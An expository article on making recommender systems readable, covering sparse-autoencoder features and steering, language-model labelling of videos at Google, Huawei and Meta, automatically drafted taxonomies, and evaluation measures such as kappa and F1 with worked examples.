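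Here the "words" can be tags and the "documents" features, or the reverse, and the choice affects which feature is matched to a tag. Suppose films tagged "love story" activate feature A strongly and feature B weakly, but A also responds to musicals and family dramas, while B responds to almost nothing else. One version of the table picks B, which the paper calls the most unique feature for the tag, and the other picks A, which it calls the most representative.

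Tags that name a person or a series matched features most cleanly. "Quentin Tarantino" activated a small and unusual set of features in all three systems the researchers labelled, and "James Bond" and "Coen brothers" did so in two. "Boring" was the least distinctive tag in two systems, where its activation was spread over many features. In the third, the least distinctive tag was "BD-R", a type of recordable disc. People call all sorts of films boring, and the disc type doesn't describe a film's content, so a recommender trained on likes would gain little from learning a direction for either tag.

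Some features were the best match for several tags. One matched "superhero", "super-hero" and "comic book", which usefully merges different ways of saying the same thing. Another matched both "archaeology" and "Indiana Jones", so a user who turned up "archaeology" hoping for documentaries would probably get adventure films. A third matched "space action", "space adventure" and "classic sci-fi", largely because users had applied all three to the first *Star Wars* film, which alone accounts for over 0.6% of all tagging.

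### Boosting a feature

To steer the recommendations, the system first divides the user's code by its total, so that the values add up to 1. The code (2.5, 1.5, 1.0, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0). It then mixes in the chosen feature at a strength α between 0 and 1:

new code = (1 − α) × old code + α × (1 for the chosen feature, 0 for the others)

Boosting the fourth feature at a strength of 0.15 multiplies the old values by 0.85 and then adds 0.15 to the fourth, giving (0.425, 0.255, 0.17, 0.15). The first three features stay in the ratio 5:3:2, so the user's earlier tastes still affect the list.

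Suppose the four features are musicals, classic Hollywood, film noir and love stories, and the decoder multiplies a film's weight on each feature by the user's value for that feature, then adds the results. The weights below are made up for illustration.

| Film | Weights on the four features | No boost | α = 0.15 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical comedy | (0.9, 0.3, 0, 0.1) | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
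| Noir thriller | (0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 1940s romance | (0, 0.9, 0.3, 0.8) | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Modern romance | (0.1, 0, 0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.53 |

The mild boost moves the 1940s romance past the thriller because the romance suits both the request and the user's liking for old films. The modern romance stays last until the boost is much stronger.

Spišák and colleagues describe a real case that looks similar. A user who had liked 33 films was getting recommendations for classic Hollywood films, musicals and film noir. Boosting "love story" at 0.15 brought in *Titanic*, *The Sound of Music* and *Casablanca*. Boosting "David Lynch" brought in *Mulholland Drive*.

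In a test across all users, the researchers found the tag that most distinguished each person's hidden films from the films the recommender had seen, then boosted that tag's feature. With ELSA and a strength of 0.1, the recommendations moved towards the tag and stayed relevant. The representative features balanced the two better than the unique ones, which could promote only some of the films with the tag. The test is fairly lenient because choosing the tag from the hidden films imitates a user who knows what they want and picks exactly the right word for it.

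With MultVAE, boosting the representative features failed completely. The same features were the most representative for many different tags, so requests for different things boosted the same features. Boosting the unique features instead helped somewhat, but the results were still worse than ELSA's.

This failure could not have been predicted from the naming results. MultVAE steered worst of the three systems, but it would have looked the most readable judging by its labels alone. It had scored best on one of the paper's two measures of selectivity, which records how few features a tag activates.

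### Models that predict the next item

The recommenders above treat a user's history as an unordered set, but sequential recommenders read it in order and predict the next item, as a language model predicts the next word. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on two such models, mainly with MovieLens films. They measured the correlation between each feature's activation and each genre, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match.

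The best feature for horror scored 0.71 and was active on 89% of horror films, while the best for drama scored 0.32 and was active on 37% of dramas. Across all genres, the best features averaged 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best single numbers in the layer the features came from. Scores were low for broad genres because the features split them into narrower groups. Some of these groups are easy to recognise but aren't in the genre list, such as Japanese anime, the *Star Wars* series, and films from 2004 and 2005.

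These codes were much less sparse than ELSA's. In the version the researchers chose, an average of 102 of the 2,048 features were active at each step, while the original layer had only 64 numbers. Each feature is easier to name than one of those numbers, but the user would have more of them to read. A version with about nine active features kept 87% of the model's nDCG, close to ELSA's result with eight.

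Klenitskiy and colleagues steered the model by setting a feature to a fixed value and letting the rest of the model run. One user's list consisted mostly of action films and thrillers. Setting the science-fiction feature to 2 added several science-fiction films, and setting it to 5 made the whole list science fiction, though still with plenty of action. Across all users, the share of a genre rose steadily with the value of its feature. For values between −2 and 2, accuracy and the variety of films recommended fell by less than 10% in most cases. The researchers advise caution with values above 5.

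Their second example matters more for an editable profile. A user was getting only science fiction films, and the researchers set the feature to 0, as a system might if the user deleted "science fiction" from a list of interests. Only some of the films disappeared. To remove them all, the researchers had to set the feature to −2, a value it never reaches naturally because its activations cannot be negative. The interest must have been stored partly elsewhere in the code, in a place the deleted label did not show.

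### Finding popularity without tags

A recommender may also favour an item simply because many people have watched it, which is a tendency that no viewer would think to tag. To find the features responsible, Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026), in *From Insight to Intervention*, built artificial users. Half had histories drawn only from the most popular tenth of the catalogue, and half from the least popular tenth. The researchers passed both groups through a trained sequential recommender and a sparse autoencoder, and compared each feature's activations:

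d = (mean for popular histories − mean for unpopular histories) / typical spread within a group

A feature that averages 2 for the first group and 1 for the second, with a spread of 0.5 in each, has a d of 2. The system then turns down features with a high positive d and turns up features with a strongly negative d. The size of each change depends on d and on how much the feature normally varies.

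This work includes better checks on cause and effect than the studies of tags and genres. Reducing the features linked to popularity spread recommendations more evenly over the catalogue, while reducing those linked to unpopular items made the spread less even. The researchers also made adjustments of the same size to random features for comparison. On MovieLens, adjusting the selected features brought 56.5% of the films into regular use in recommendations, compared with 47.9% for the random ones. The gap was similar on a dataset of beer reviews.

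The advantage was much smaller on restaurant data from Yelp, at 35.9% against 34.0%. With the strictest rule for choosing features, the random ones did slightly better, at 34.5% against 34.1%. On Yelp, at least, the features most clearly linked to popularity had little or no more influence than random ones on how often the system recommended unpopular places. The paper nevertheless describes its method as consistently superior across all the datasets.

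### When a label does not explain the ranking

A feature can steer recommendations even if it did not produce the original ones. The decoder maps the science-fiction feature to a direction that points towards science-fiction films, so moving any user far enough in that direction will raise those films in the ranking, even if the user's original recommendations never depended on the feature. Finding out what a feature contributed requires removing it and seeing what changes. In the science-fiction example, a good part of the list remained after the feature was removed.

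Kim's original method had a second step that measured how much the output depends on the concept. Göpfert and colleagues point out that one could measure this for ratings too, and that the result would differ from user to user, but they did not pursue it. *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (2025) instead trains a sparse autoencoder to preserve both the embeddings and the recommender's predictions about users and items, which should favour features that affect the ranking. The features correspond to genre, popularity and trends over time. The paper describes its attempts to adjust recommendations with them as preliminary.

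Researchers also disagree about how much sparse autoencoders add. Spišák and colleagues criticise an earlier study by Wang and colleagues (2024) as over-optimistic for implying that the technique would suit any recommender, and they offer MultVAE as a counterexample. Klenitskiy and colleagues compared their own autoencoder with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on genre labels, each yielding a direction much like a concept activation vector. The probes matched the genres better, with an average correlation of 0.70 against 0.44 for the autoencoder. In steering, the probes did about as well as the autoencoder for science fiction, action and fantasy, better for children's films and worse for westerns. The researchers count this as a success for the autoencoder because it had seen no labels. A platform that already has labels could take the same results as a reason to use probes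 instead.

Researchers are having the same argument about language models. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) defends sparse autoencoders, claiming in its full title that they "can outperform simple baselines". It also repeats Paulo and Belrose's warning that the features may not be a complete list of what a model represents. An interest missing from a user's profile may therefore still affect their feed.

Sparse autoencoders train without labels, but someone still has to name their features. In the ELSA system, only 834 of the 8,192 features were the most specific match for any tag. Some of the rest may never become active, and others may capture patterns that nobody has a word for. The procedure can still assign each active feature its nearest tag, even when the match is poor, so a display of every label would look more complete than it is. A service without MovieLens's volunteers would need another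 source of labels. Spišák and colleagues suggest having language models read full descriptions of the items.

All of these results come from recorded data or simulations, and no one in these studies looked at a list of features and changed one they thought was wrong. The experiments also steer a single model. Spišák and colleagues intend their method for retrieval, so on a service with several stages the boosted films would only become candidates, and a separate ranking model that didn't receive the request could still rank them last.

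## Language models that categorise content

A service without volunteers like MovieLens's can use a language model to write its labels. Language models learn to read, label and write natural language from large amounts of text, and multimodal versions also accept images and sound. Such a model can use a video's title, description and a few frames to label it "street food" or "calming" before anyone has watched it. It can also name a group of videos that a recommender has put together without explanation.

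*LLM-Powered Nuanced Video Attribute Annotation for Enhanced Recommendations* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind that Google engineers, some of them at YouTube, run on a large short-video service. The system labels videos with "vibes" such as authentic, inspiring, calming and energetic. The engineers first choose and define the labels. A large model then labels a sample, people check the results, and a smaller model learns to label everything else. As the content changes, the engineers revise the definitions and repeat the labelling.

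### A fixed list or free wording

With a taxonomy, the model chooses from a fixed list of categories, so all street-food videos get the same label, and a user who removes "street food" removes them together. But a video about something that isn't on the list ends up in the nearest category or under "other". With an open vocabulary, the model writes whatever words fit. It might label one video "Taiwanese night-market noodles" and a similar one "street eats in Taipei", which brings back the problem of people using different words for the same thing.

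A fixed list can still be very long. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM4Tag*, describe a system at Huawei that chooses from millions of tags, far too many to include in a prompt. It first collects a few dozen candidates: tags whose descriptions resemble the item's text, and tags that similar items already have. A language model picks the best of these. A second prompt then asks whether each chosen tag is relevant, yes or no, and the system turns the model's internal scores for the two answers into a confidence between 0 and 1:

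confidence = e^s(yes) / (e^s(yes) + e^s(no))

If a tag scores 3 for yes and 1 for no, its confidence is e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or 0.88. The system drops tags with low confidence. Borrowing candidate tags from similar items helps when an item's own text is uninformative. Because the system reuses its finished tags this way, borrowing can also spread mistakes to later items.

*Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (2026) applies the same two steps to images. The first prompt cuts the number of candidate labels nearly twentyfold, which leaves far fewer to check with yes-or-no questions.

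*Describe What You See with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) has a model write a full, free-form caption from a video's frames and sound, then gives the caption to an ordinary recommender. A caption holds more detail than a tag, but users can't switch a caption off as they can a tag. Guo and colleagues at Meta combine the two approaches by storing interests at coarse and intermediate levels and in open wording. They use the coarse entries for stable organisation and the open ones to find specific videos.

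Either kind of label can match posts that a keyword would miss. In *Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025), people built their own feeds on the social network Bluesky. Some participants could describe what they wanted in a sentence but couldn't find a keyword for it. The researchers then added topics that a language model infers from the meaning of each post.

### Drafting the categories

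Experts used to write taxonomies by hand. *TnT-LLM* (Wan, Safavi and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to do most of this work for conversations between people and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. A model first summarised each conversation in about 20 words. GPT-4 drafted a list of categories from the first 200 summaries, then checked the list against further batches of 200, revising it each time to address conversations it handled badly. A final prompt checked the list's format and quality. The researchers specified the purpose and size of each list, with 10 categories for what users were trying to do and 25 for the subject. They ran the process ten times, kept the best result, and lightly edited the wording by hand.

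*How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) compared this method with newer ones on software-engineering texts and judged the method's taxonomies about as good as human ones. Another method, CLIMB, was 15 to 40 times faster and 8 to 49 times cheaper, but did worse when classifying a text correctly required technical inference, not just matching similar wording.

Wan and colleagues report that less than 0.5% of conversations fell outside their categories, but this figure depends on the language model's own decisions about where each conversation belonged. When *EvoTaxo* (Li, Ma and Ye, 2026) applied the method to posts from two Reddit communities, a separate model classified 26 to 29% of posts as fitting none of the categories. The two studies used different texts and different models, so the figures don't contradict each other. But using the same model to write the categories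 and sort items into them tends to overstate how complete the categories are.

### Defining a label

A category like "cooking" needs little explanation, but people disagree about what makes a video "authentic". At Google, expert raters label a set of example videos, discuss the cases they disagree on, and revise the definition until their ratings are consistent. This "golden set" serves as the standard for the model. With one early prompt, the model rejected some vlogs because they were more heavily edited than other authentic videos. After reviewing the errors, the engineers told the model to give more weight to how genuinely creators presented themselves than to how much they had edited.

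For one attribute, Long and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro and outside human raters with the golden set. Precision is the share of a rater's positive labels that are right, recall is the share of true cases that the rater finds, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0% | 77.9% | 81.3% |
| Outside raters | 76.8% | 53.7% | 63.2% |

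The outside raters missed almost half of the videos that the experts had labelled. They came from vendors and worked within a budget, whereas the engineers had refined the model's instructions by checking where it disagreed with the experts. The result shows that a carefully instructed model can reproduce the judgement of Google's experts better than hired raters do, but ordinary viewers might disagree with those experts about what is authentic.

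The engineers also revise definitions after live experiments and treat the effect on users as the ultimate measure of quality. This makes sense for improving a feed, but it could make the labels harder to understand. If a broader definition of "calming" satisfies viewers more, the label may come to cover videos that few people would call calming.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can be a misleading way to compare a model's labels with a person's, because two raters who both say "no" to nearly everything will agree most of the time by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

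κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept the same overall share of yes and no answers but gave them out at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. For example, suppose a person and a model each decide whether 100 posts are about cooking:

| | Model says yes | Model says no |
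|---|---|---|
| Person says yes | 40 | 5 |
| Person says no | 5 | 50 |

Two raters agree on 90 of 100 posts, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each labels 45% of the posts yes and 55% no, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.80.

If instead the two raters agreed on 90 noes and never agreed that a post was about cooking, with the same five disagreements each way, raw agreement would still be 90%. But chance agreement would be 90.5%, so kappa would be about −0.05.

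Wan and colleagues had people label 400 English conversations. Pairs of people agreed on the main subject with a kappa of 0.62, and GPT-4 agreed with the human majority vote with a kappa of 0.70. The comparison is somewhat biased in GPT-4's favour, because a majority vote removes some of the individual raters' mistakes.

GPT-4 did much worse when asked for every subject that applied. People's choices matched each other's with a kappa of 0.47, but GPT-4's matched the human consensus at only 0.10. It tended to include anything relevant, finding 75% of the labels people had chosen, but only 44% of its labels were correct. A recommender that made this kind of error would add the label "food" to a travel video because of one restaurant scene, then show it to someone who asked for cooking. Newer models may add fewer wrong labels.

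### The check on Meta's judge

Meta uses a multimodal language model to check whether Instagram delivers what people ask for. The model judges whether a delivered video matches a stated interest. It is separate from the model that selected the video and uses the video itself rather than captions or metadata, so a misleading caption can't cause the same error in both models.

Guo and colleagues compared versions of the judge with human labels on 137 pairs. Each version agreed with the labels on 93 to 98% of the pairs, or roughly 3 to 10 disagreements, and kappa was 0.86 to 0.95. Meta repeats the check when it changes the prompt or the model. The paper describes each pair as a video and an interest in one place, and as an event from a user's history and an interest in another, so it is not entirely clear which kind of pair people labelled.

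The set deliberately contains more edge cases than Instagram's normal traffic, and Guo and colleagues warn that it is not representative. Edge cases are usually harder, so the judge may do better on ordinary videos, but kappa also depends on the proportion of matches to mismatches. The figures show that the judge decides much as people do on this set, but they don't give its error rate on the feed.

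### Why rare topics are hard

When a topic is rare, even an accurate classifier can tag more posts wrongly than correctly. For example, a beekeeping classifier might tag 95% of the posts about beekeeping (its sensitivity) and leave 98% of the others untagged (its specificity). If 1% of posts are about beekeeping, then 10,000 posts include 100 on the topic, and the classifier tags 95 of them. It also wrongly tags 2% of the other 9,900, which is 198 posts. So only 95 of the 293 tagged posts, or 32%, are about beekeeping.

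The share of correct tags depends heavily on how common the topic is, even though the classifier stays the same:

| Share of posts on the topic | Raw agreement with the truth | Kappa | Tagged posts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.5% | 0.93 | 98% |
| 10% | 97.7% | 0.88 | 84% |
| 1% | 98.0% | 0.48 | 32% |

Raw agreement is highest in the last row, where the tags are worst. A random sample of 1,000 posts would contain only about 10 on beekeeping, too few for a reliable test, so testers add examples of the topic. But if half the test set is about beekeeping, the classifier gets the excellent scores in the first row.

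The same tag can be accurate enough for removing a topic but not for adding one. If a user asks for beekeeping and the system selects posts by this tag alone, two out of three will be about something else. A user who asks for no beekeeping will hardly notice a problem, because the system hides 95% of the beekeeping posts and only 2% of the rest.

Asking the model to verify each tag, as the Huawei system does, could help a great deal. If the second check were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, 90 of the 95 correct tags and 4 of the 198 false ones would remain, raising precision to 96%. In practice the errors probably overlap, because a model that mistook a honey recipe for a beekeeping video because of the recipe's title may well do so again.

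### Labelling the whole catalogue

Running a large model on every upload is expensive, so Long and colleagues use one for 100,000 to a million videos a day, prioritising those that are new, trending or likely to have a large effect. If a live experiment shows that an attribute is useful, they train a much smaller network to reproduce the large model's labels and its probability for each. The small network handles about ten million videos a day. The paper reports "only minor quality loss" but gives no figure.

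The small network takes compact inputs, such as embeddings, that the service has already computed for each video. It resembles a concept activation vector in this respect, but its labels come from Gemini instead of users' tags and it isn't limited to a straight direction. The network can only reproduce distinctions that its inputs contain, so more labels from Gemini won't help if those inputs don't separate sincere videos from staged ones.

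In a similar step, Wan and colleagues turned each conversation into an embedding and trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, on GPT-4's labels. The classifier matched people's choice of main subject in 64.0% of conversations, and GPT-4 matched it in 63.8%. The small model was about as accurate as GPT-4, but both disagreed with people on more than a third of the conversations.

At the retrieval stage, Google's service searches the videos with a given label for ones that suit the viewer and adds them to the candidates for the feed. In an experiment with one attribute, this raised what the paper calls satisfied consumption by 0.21% and the share of users taking part in making content by 0.49%. Other models or simple rules, rather than the viewer, choose the label by predicting who would like "calming" videos, for example, and when to look for them.

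### When topics change

A fixed taxonomy may have no category for new events. Li and colleagues designed EvoTaxo to update its categories as posts arrive. Each category has a short definition and lists of signs that a post does or does not belong there. For every new post, a language model assigns an existing category, skips the post, or proposes a change such as a new subtopic. Li and colleagues tested EvoTaxo on 18,394 posts from a Reddit community about raids by ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

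The system doesn't act on a single proposal. It collects them for a month, then groups those that are similar in meaning. A second grouping also takes dates into account:

distance = 0.5 × difference in meaning + 0.5 × difference in date

This lets a burst of posts about one event form its own group if it has at least ten proposals. A language model then reviews each group, and a final review removes overlapping or conflicting changes. In June 2025, when discussion turned to protests, the system added subtopics for safety planning, community defence, and opposition by states and local governments.

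Li and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, using another community's posts about opiates. The full version left 22% of posts without a category. Without the grouping by date, that share rose to 50%. Removing the final review instead lowered it to 17%, but the taxonomy grew from 25 entries to 70, many of which overlapped. So a low share of unsorted posts doesn't by itself mean that the categories are good. Most of the quality scores in these tests come from other models, and Li and colleagues note that experts might judge differently.

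Sometimes the categories are adequate but the subject, such as a product that came out last week, isn't in the language model's training data. The Huawei system searches the web and its own records for definitions and recently tagged examples, and adds them to the prompt. Retraining the model for every new subject would be slower and more costly.

Changes to the taxonomy can also make a user's saved choices ambiguous. If "immigration news" splits into protests and congressional oversight, someone who muted the old category probably wants both muted, but someone who asked for more of it may want only one. Li and colleagues did not face this problem because no one had saved preferences using their taxonomy.

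### Naming a cluster

Naming a cluster means finding words to describe a group that an algorithm has already formed. Wan and colleagues did this to compare it with their own method. They turned conversations into embeddings and grouped nearby ones with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. They then sampled 200 conversations from each cluster, had GPT-4 summarise each one, and asked it to name and describe the cluster based on the summaries.

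Raters tested the names by reading a conversation with two labels, its own and a random one from the same list, and choosing the more accurate one. Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4's names for the clusters did well at identifying a conversation's subject but poorly at identifying what the user was trying to do. The embeddings had grouped the conversations mainly by subject, so a cluster could contain many different aims and no single name would fit them all.

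The researchers also used GPT-4 as a rater. Its choice between the two labels tended to depend on their order in the prompt, especially when the labels were poor, so the researchers randomised the order and averaged several runs.

A random alternative makes the test easy. If a cluster called "street food" really consists of travel videos from Asia, a clip of a noodle stall still fits "street food" better than "tax advice". Using the most similar name on the list as the alternative would make the test harder. It would also help to check which items elsewhere in the catalogue fit the name. Suppose 80 of the cluster's 100 videos show street food, but the catalogue has 400 such videos. The name is right for 80% of the cluster, yet a user who removes the cluster removes only a fifth of the street food, along with 20 other videos.

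Some clusters of videos may have no good name. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried grouping videos on a Google service by their audio and visual embeddings. Videos in a cluster looked and sounded alike but often had no subject in common. Clusters formed from words associated with the videos led to better descriptions of users' interests.

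### Poor titles and missing details

The information a model receives about an item limits how good its label can be. Wang and colleagues found that titles were more useful for summarising a person's interests than descriptions, which often contain promotional text and music credits, or automatically assigned keywords, which tended to be too broad. But many short videos have titles like "wait for it", which don't indicate the subject, and others have false titles.

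Adding frames helps, but a few frames can misrepresent a whole video. *Leveraging Modality Tags for Enhanced Cross-Modal Video Retrieval* (2025) describes a clip of someone cooking on a stage. The last frame showed a singer in a new scene, so the model tagged the clip "singing", which made it harder to find by searching for cooking.

Models can also invent details. *Who You Are Matters* (2025) raises this risk, so it used trained raters to compare its tags for 359 short videos with tags from GPT-4o. The paper claims that its tags were superior, but if its counts are in the usual order of wins, ties and losses, its tags were better for 125 videos, equal for 90 and worse for 144.

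Some qualities of a video are hard to put into words. *LinkedOut* (2025) argues that existing systems struggle with visual humour and the pace of a story. It proposes feeding a video model's internal representation directly to the recommender, without first turning the video into text. This might improve the ranking, but the signals would again be numbers that users can't read.

Classification can also be less accurate in languages other than English. In Wan and colleagues' study, one small classifier matched GPT-4's label for the main subject in 71% of English conversations and 55% of those in other languages. Using a different embedding model raised these figures to 73% and 67%, which closed much of the gap. The figures don't reflect any mistakes GPT-4 made in other languages, because its labels were treated as correct.

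Creators who spam hashtags could also word their descriptions to influence the classifier. In a 2024 post for creators, YouTube acknowledged that creators wonder whether file names, categories, tags and hashtags affect how their videos perform. A false label is harder to get if the classifier checks the frames and sound as well as the description, though a creator could still choose footage and music to get the label they want.

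### The cost of computing labels

A video's label can be reused for every viewer, so the computation needed for labelling grows with the number of uploads, not the number of users, though it is still large. EvoTaxo used 35.3 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to build its taxonomy from 15,846 posts about opiates, or about 2,200 per post. On the same posts, TnT-LLM used 60.9 million and TaxoAdapt used 164.4 million. At EvoTaxo's rate, ten million items a day would take about 22 billion tokens a day.

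Chain-of-Layer used far fewer tokens than EvoTaxo, less than a million, and left 16% of the posts without a category, compared with EvoTaxo's 22%. But it had 40 categories at the lowest level, compared with EvoTaxo's 19, and posts were harder to assign clearly to one of them. Using more tokens for labelling therefore produced clearer categories in this test, but not wider coverage.

Services can also lower the cost of each label. Long and colleagues got two to three times as many labels from the same hardware by storing the model's numbers less precisely, adjusting how many videos it processed at once, and dividing the model differently among machines. The choice of model affects cost far more. On the related task of inferring a user's interests, Guo and colleagues estimate that Gemini 2.5 Pro costs about 216 times as much to run as a specialised model with three billion parameters.

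Meta also shares annotations between users. Many profiles contain the same interests, and each interest needs annotations such as a standard wording and whether it is sensitive. Meta used to request these separately for each person. It now annotates each distinct phrase once and reuses the result, which removed about 98% of the requests. Each user's interests, viewing history and edits stay in that user's own record. The saving applies only to the phrases in profiles, so Meta still has to analyse each new video separately.

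## Turning a viewing history into named interests

Someone who watches a video labelled "street food" may not like street food, since the video may simply have come up next. An interest profile, the readable list of a user's inferred interests, has to condense hundreds of viewings into a few phrases that the user would recognise.

Google and Meta have both built systems that turn viewing histories into named interests for very large video services. Wang and colleagues at Google generate "personas", mainly to find videos the existing recommender would miss. Meta runs more checks on each entry in its profiles because users can read and edit them.

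### Grouping videos before naming them

Google's method starts by sorting a person's watched videos into groups. It describes each video by its "salient terms", which are words and two-word phrases with weights from 0 to 1. The grouping procedure comes from *Large Language Models for User Interest Journeys* (2023), which aimed to name each group as the user would have described it. A program takes the videos in the order the person watched them and compares each one with the existing groups:

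similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

Here a and b are the lists of weights for the video and the group, and the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares. Suppose a group has the weights 0.8 for "noodles" and 0.6 for "street food", and a new video has 0.9 for "street food" and 0.3 for "Bangkok". They share only "street food", so the dot product is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The lengths are 1 and 0.95, which gives a similarity of 0.57. The video joins the group if the threshold is 0.1, the default in the 2023 paper. A threshold of 0.6 would put it in a new group, and the user might later see two entries instead of one. At the end, the program drops groups with too few videos, which keeps a stray click out of the profile.

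The system then gives a language model a few titles from each group and asks it to name the interest. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the model described one person's titles as "bengali tv shows" when it received them as a plain list, but named individual series, such as "mon ditey chai" and "icche putul", when it received them in groups. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the second would let the person drop one series and keep the others.

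The researchers compared formats using data from several hundred people who had clicked on written topics to see more videos about them. They scored each generated profile by how closely its meaning matched the topics the person had clicked. Profiles generated from grouped titles, with two worked examples in the prompt, scored highest. Grouping probably helps because a model that sees one subject at a time is less likely to produce a phrase broad enough to cover everything.

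### A small model that works in the background

Gemini Pro wrote clearly better summaries than the smaller Gemini Flash, but the still larger Ultra did little better than Pro. Running Pro for billions of users would cost too much, so the researchers used distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce a large one's answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote personas in several steps for tens of thousands of people who had consented to this use of their data. The researchers discarded answers with the wrong format or the wrong number of interests, then trained Flash and the smaller Gemini Nano to do the whole job in one step. Before this training, Nano followed the instructions in 0.07% of cases and Flash in 1.82%. Afterwards, both did so more than 99% of the time.

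For each group of videos, the model names the existing interest and suggests three related topics that would be new to the person. Gemini Nano came close to Gemini Flash in summarizing existing interests, but an automatic judge rated its new topics slightly less creative than those from Gemini 1.5 Pro.

When someone opens the site, the system looks for a stored persona. If it finds none, or only an old one, it starts writing a new one in the background and builds the current feed without waiting for it. A new persona therefore affects only later visits, and the system can miss a short-lived interest.

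### From a phrase to videos

For each request, the system picks one existing interest and one new topic at random. Google's retrieval model then searches only videos related in meaning to the chosen phrase and retrieves those near the user's embedding, a list of unnamed numbers. The results join the other candidates, and the ordinary ranking model selects which to show.

In a live experiment of more than 30 days, the personas raised watch time by 0.04%, the number of active users by 0.03%, and the number of topics people engaged with by 0.04%. All three gains were statistically significant, and casual users accounted for most of the improvement in satisfied watch time. On a service with billions of users, a few hundredths of a percent is many people, but the typical user's feed can hardly have changed. The experiment ran on Nano and grouped videos by how they looked and sounded, which had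 produced worse personas than the best version of the method in the earlier comparison.

The ranking model showed videos from the new topics 41% less often than videos from existing interests, but people were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they were shown. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ranker fails to show good suggestions. It may also have shown only the new-topic videos that suited the viewer unusually well, which would raise their watch rate.

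### What viewers thought of the labels

Google surveyed thousands of recent users in the United States. It showed each person three representative videos from one group in their history and asked whether they remembered watching them. Those who did then saw the model's label for the group. Over 80% said the label summarised the videos "very closely" or "extremely closely", and 71% expressed strong interest in seeing more on the topic. In another survey, 57% preferred the generated interests to topics from Google's knowledge graph (a database of named people, places and things), and 20% rated the two equally good.

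People had to remember the videos to judge a summary of them, but this requirement leaves out the videos they watched with least attention, which are the most likely to produce an interest they don't have. A good accuracy rating was also fairly easy to get, because a label as broad as "cooking" would closely summarise three cooking videos. Each person rated only one group, so the 80% does not measure whether the whole profile describes them.

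Dissatisfied users mainly complained that the persona left out a main interest, treated occasional viewing as an interest, listed something out of date, or was repetitive. Meta's system has a step to address each of the last three problems, but one of those steps makes the persona more likely to leave out interests.

### Checking an interest against the user's own activity

Meta's system also groups related activity before giving it to a language model, which proposes candidate interests. It chooses activity that covers many topics, not just the most recent ones. Guo and colleagues check the candidates separately afterward, so the system doesn't show a phrase just because it sounds plausible.

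The most important check is grounding, which means looking for user activity that supports a stated interest. The system embeds the phrase in a space where posts are close together if the same people engage with them, then searches the user's history for nearby posts. It also runs a second search based on the posts' content. The posts that either search finds form the interest's support set.

The system uses the support set to drop interests with too little behind them, and to put the rest in order according to what the user did and how recently. It also uses the set to find duplicates. One simple measure of overlap is

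overlap = posts that support both interests / posts that support either

Suppose one person's "sourdough" and "home baking" interests are each based on six posts, five of them shared. The overlap is 5/7, or 0.71, so the list needs only one of the phrases. Another person may watch sourdough videos and, separately, dozens of cake videos. The two phrases then share no posts, so the list should include both, even though comparing the words alone would give the same result as for the first person.

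Finally, the system ranks the remaining interests and displays some of them. An inferred interest may expire if the activity behind it fades. Interests that a user adds don't need any past activity and stay until the user changes them.

### How accurate the profiles are

Meta asked 393 users to review the interests on their lists. They gave 7,261 ratings, about 18 per person, and judged roughly 88.5% of the entries accurate. This is the most direct evidence that people can read such a profile and recognise themselves in it. However, the ratings cover only the entries Meta chose to display, which are presumably among its safest, and they don't measure which interests the lists lack.

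A separate test also counted missing interests. Users confirmed or rejected proposed interests and added any that were missing. The test then scored three models against these corrected lists using F1, which combines precision and recall and was also used in the test of Google's video labels.

| | Precision, first ten | Recall, first ten | F1, first ten | F1, whole profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
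| Meta's specialised model | 80.7% | 29.0% | 39.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.8% | 25.7% | 36.3% | 70.5% |
| Meta's previous model | 56.9% | 12.8% | 19.1% | 42.8% |

Recall is low largely because each list has only ten entries. If about eight correct entries cover 29% of a person's interests, that person has around 28 interests, and even a perfect list of ten would cover only about 36% of them.

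Guo and colleagues emphasise the first ten entries, where Meta's model, which they trained specifically for that task, scores slightly higher than Gemini. Meta's model is also far cheaper to run. But Gemini scores much higher on the whole profile, which matters because the recommender uses more interests than the screen shows.

### How much evidence to require

Meta shows an inferred interest only if at least three events in the user's history support it. Guo and colleagues tested this threshold against profiles written by a language model. The last two columns below are calculated from their percentages, assuming each correct entry matches one of 100 interests in the reference profiles.

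| Events required | Precision | Recall | Correct entries kept | Wrong entries kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 46.2% | 46 | 20 |
| At least one | 74.5% | 41.5% | 42 | 14 |
| At least three | 77.4% | 28.7% | 29 | 8 |

Requiring one event removes about five correct entries and six wrong ones. Raising the requirement to three removes another six wrong entries but also 13 correct ones. Meta chose the stricter rule because it puts precision first for a list that people will read. The choice is understandable because wrong entries are embarrassing and users can't see which ones are missing, but it works against people with many small interests. With Meta's matching method, only 54.4% of the events in users' histories matched a remaining interest. A Gemini judge rated 77.2% of the matches relevant.

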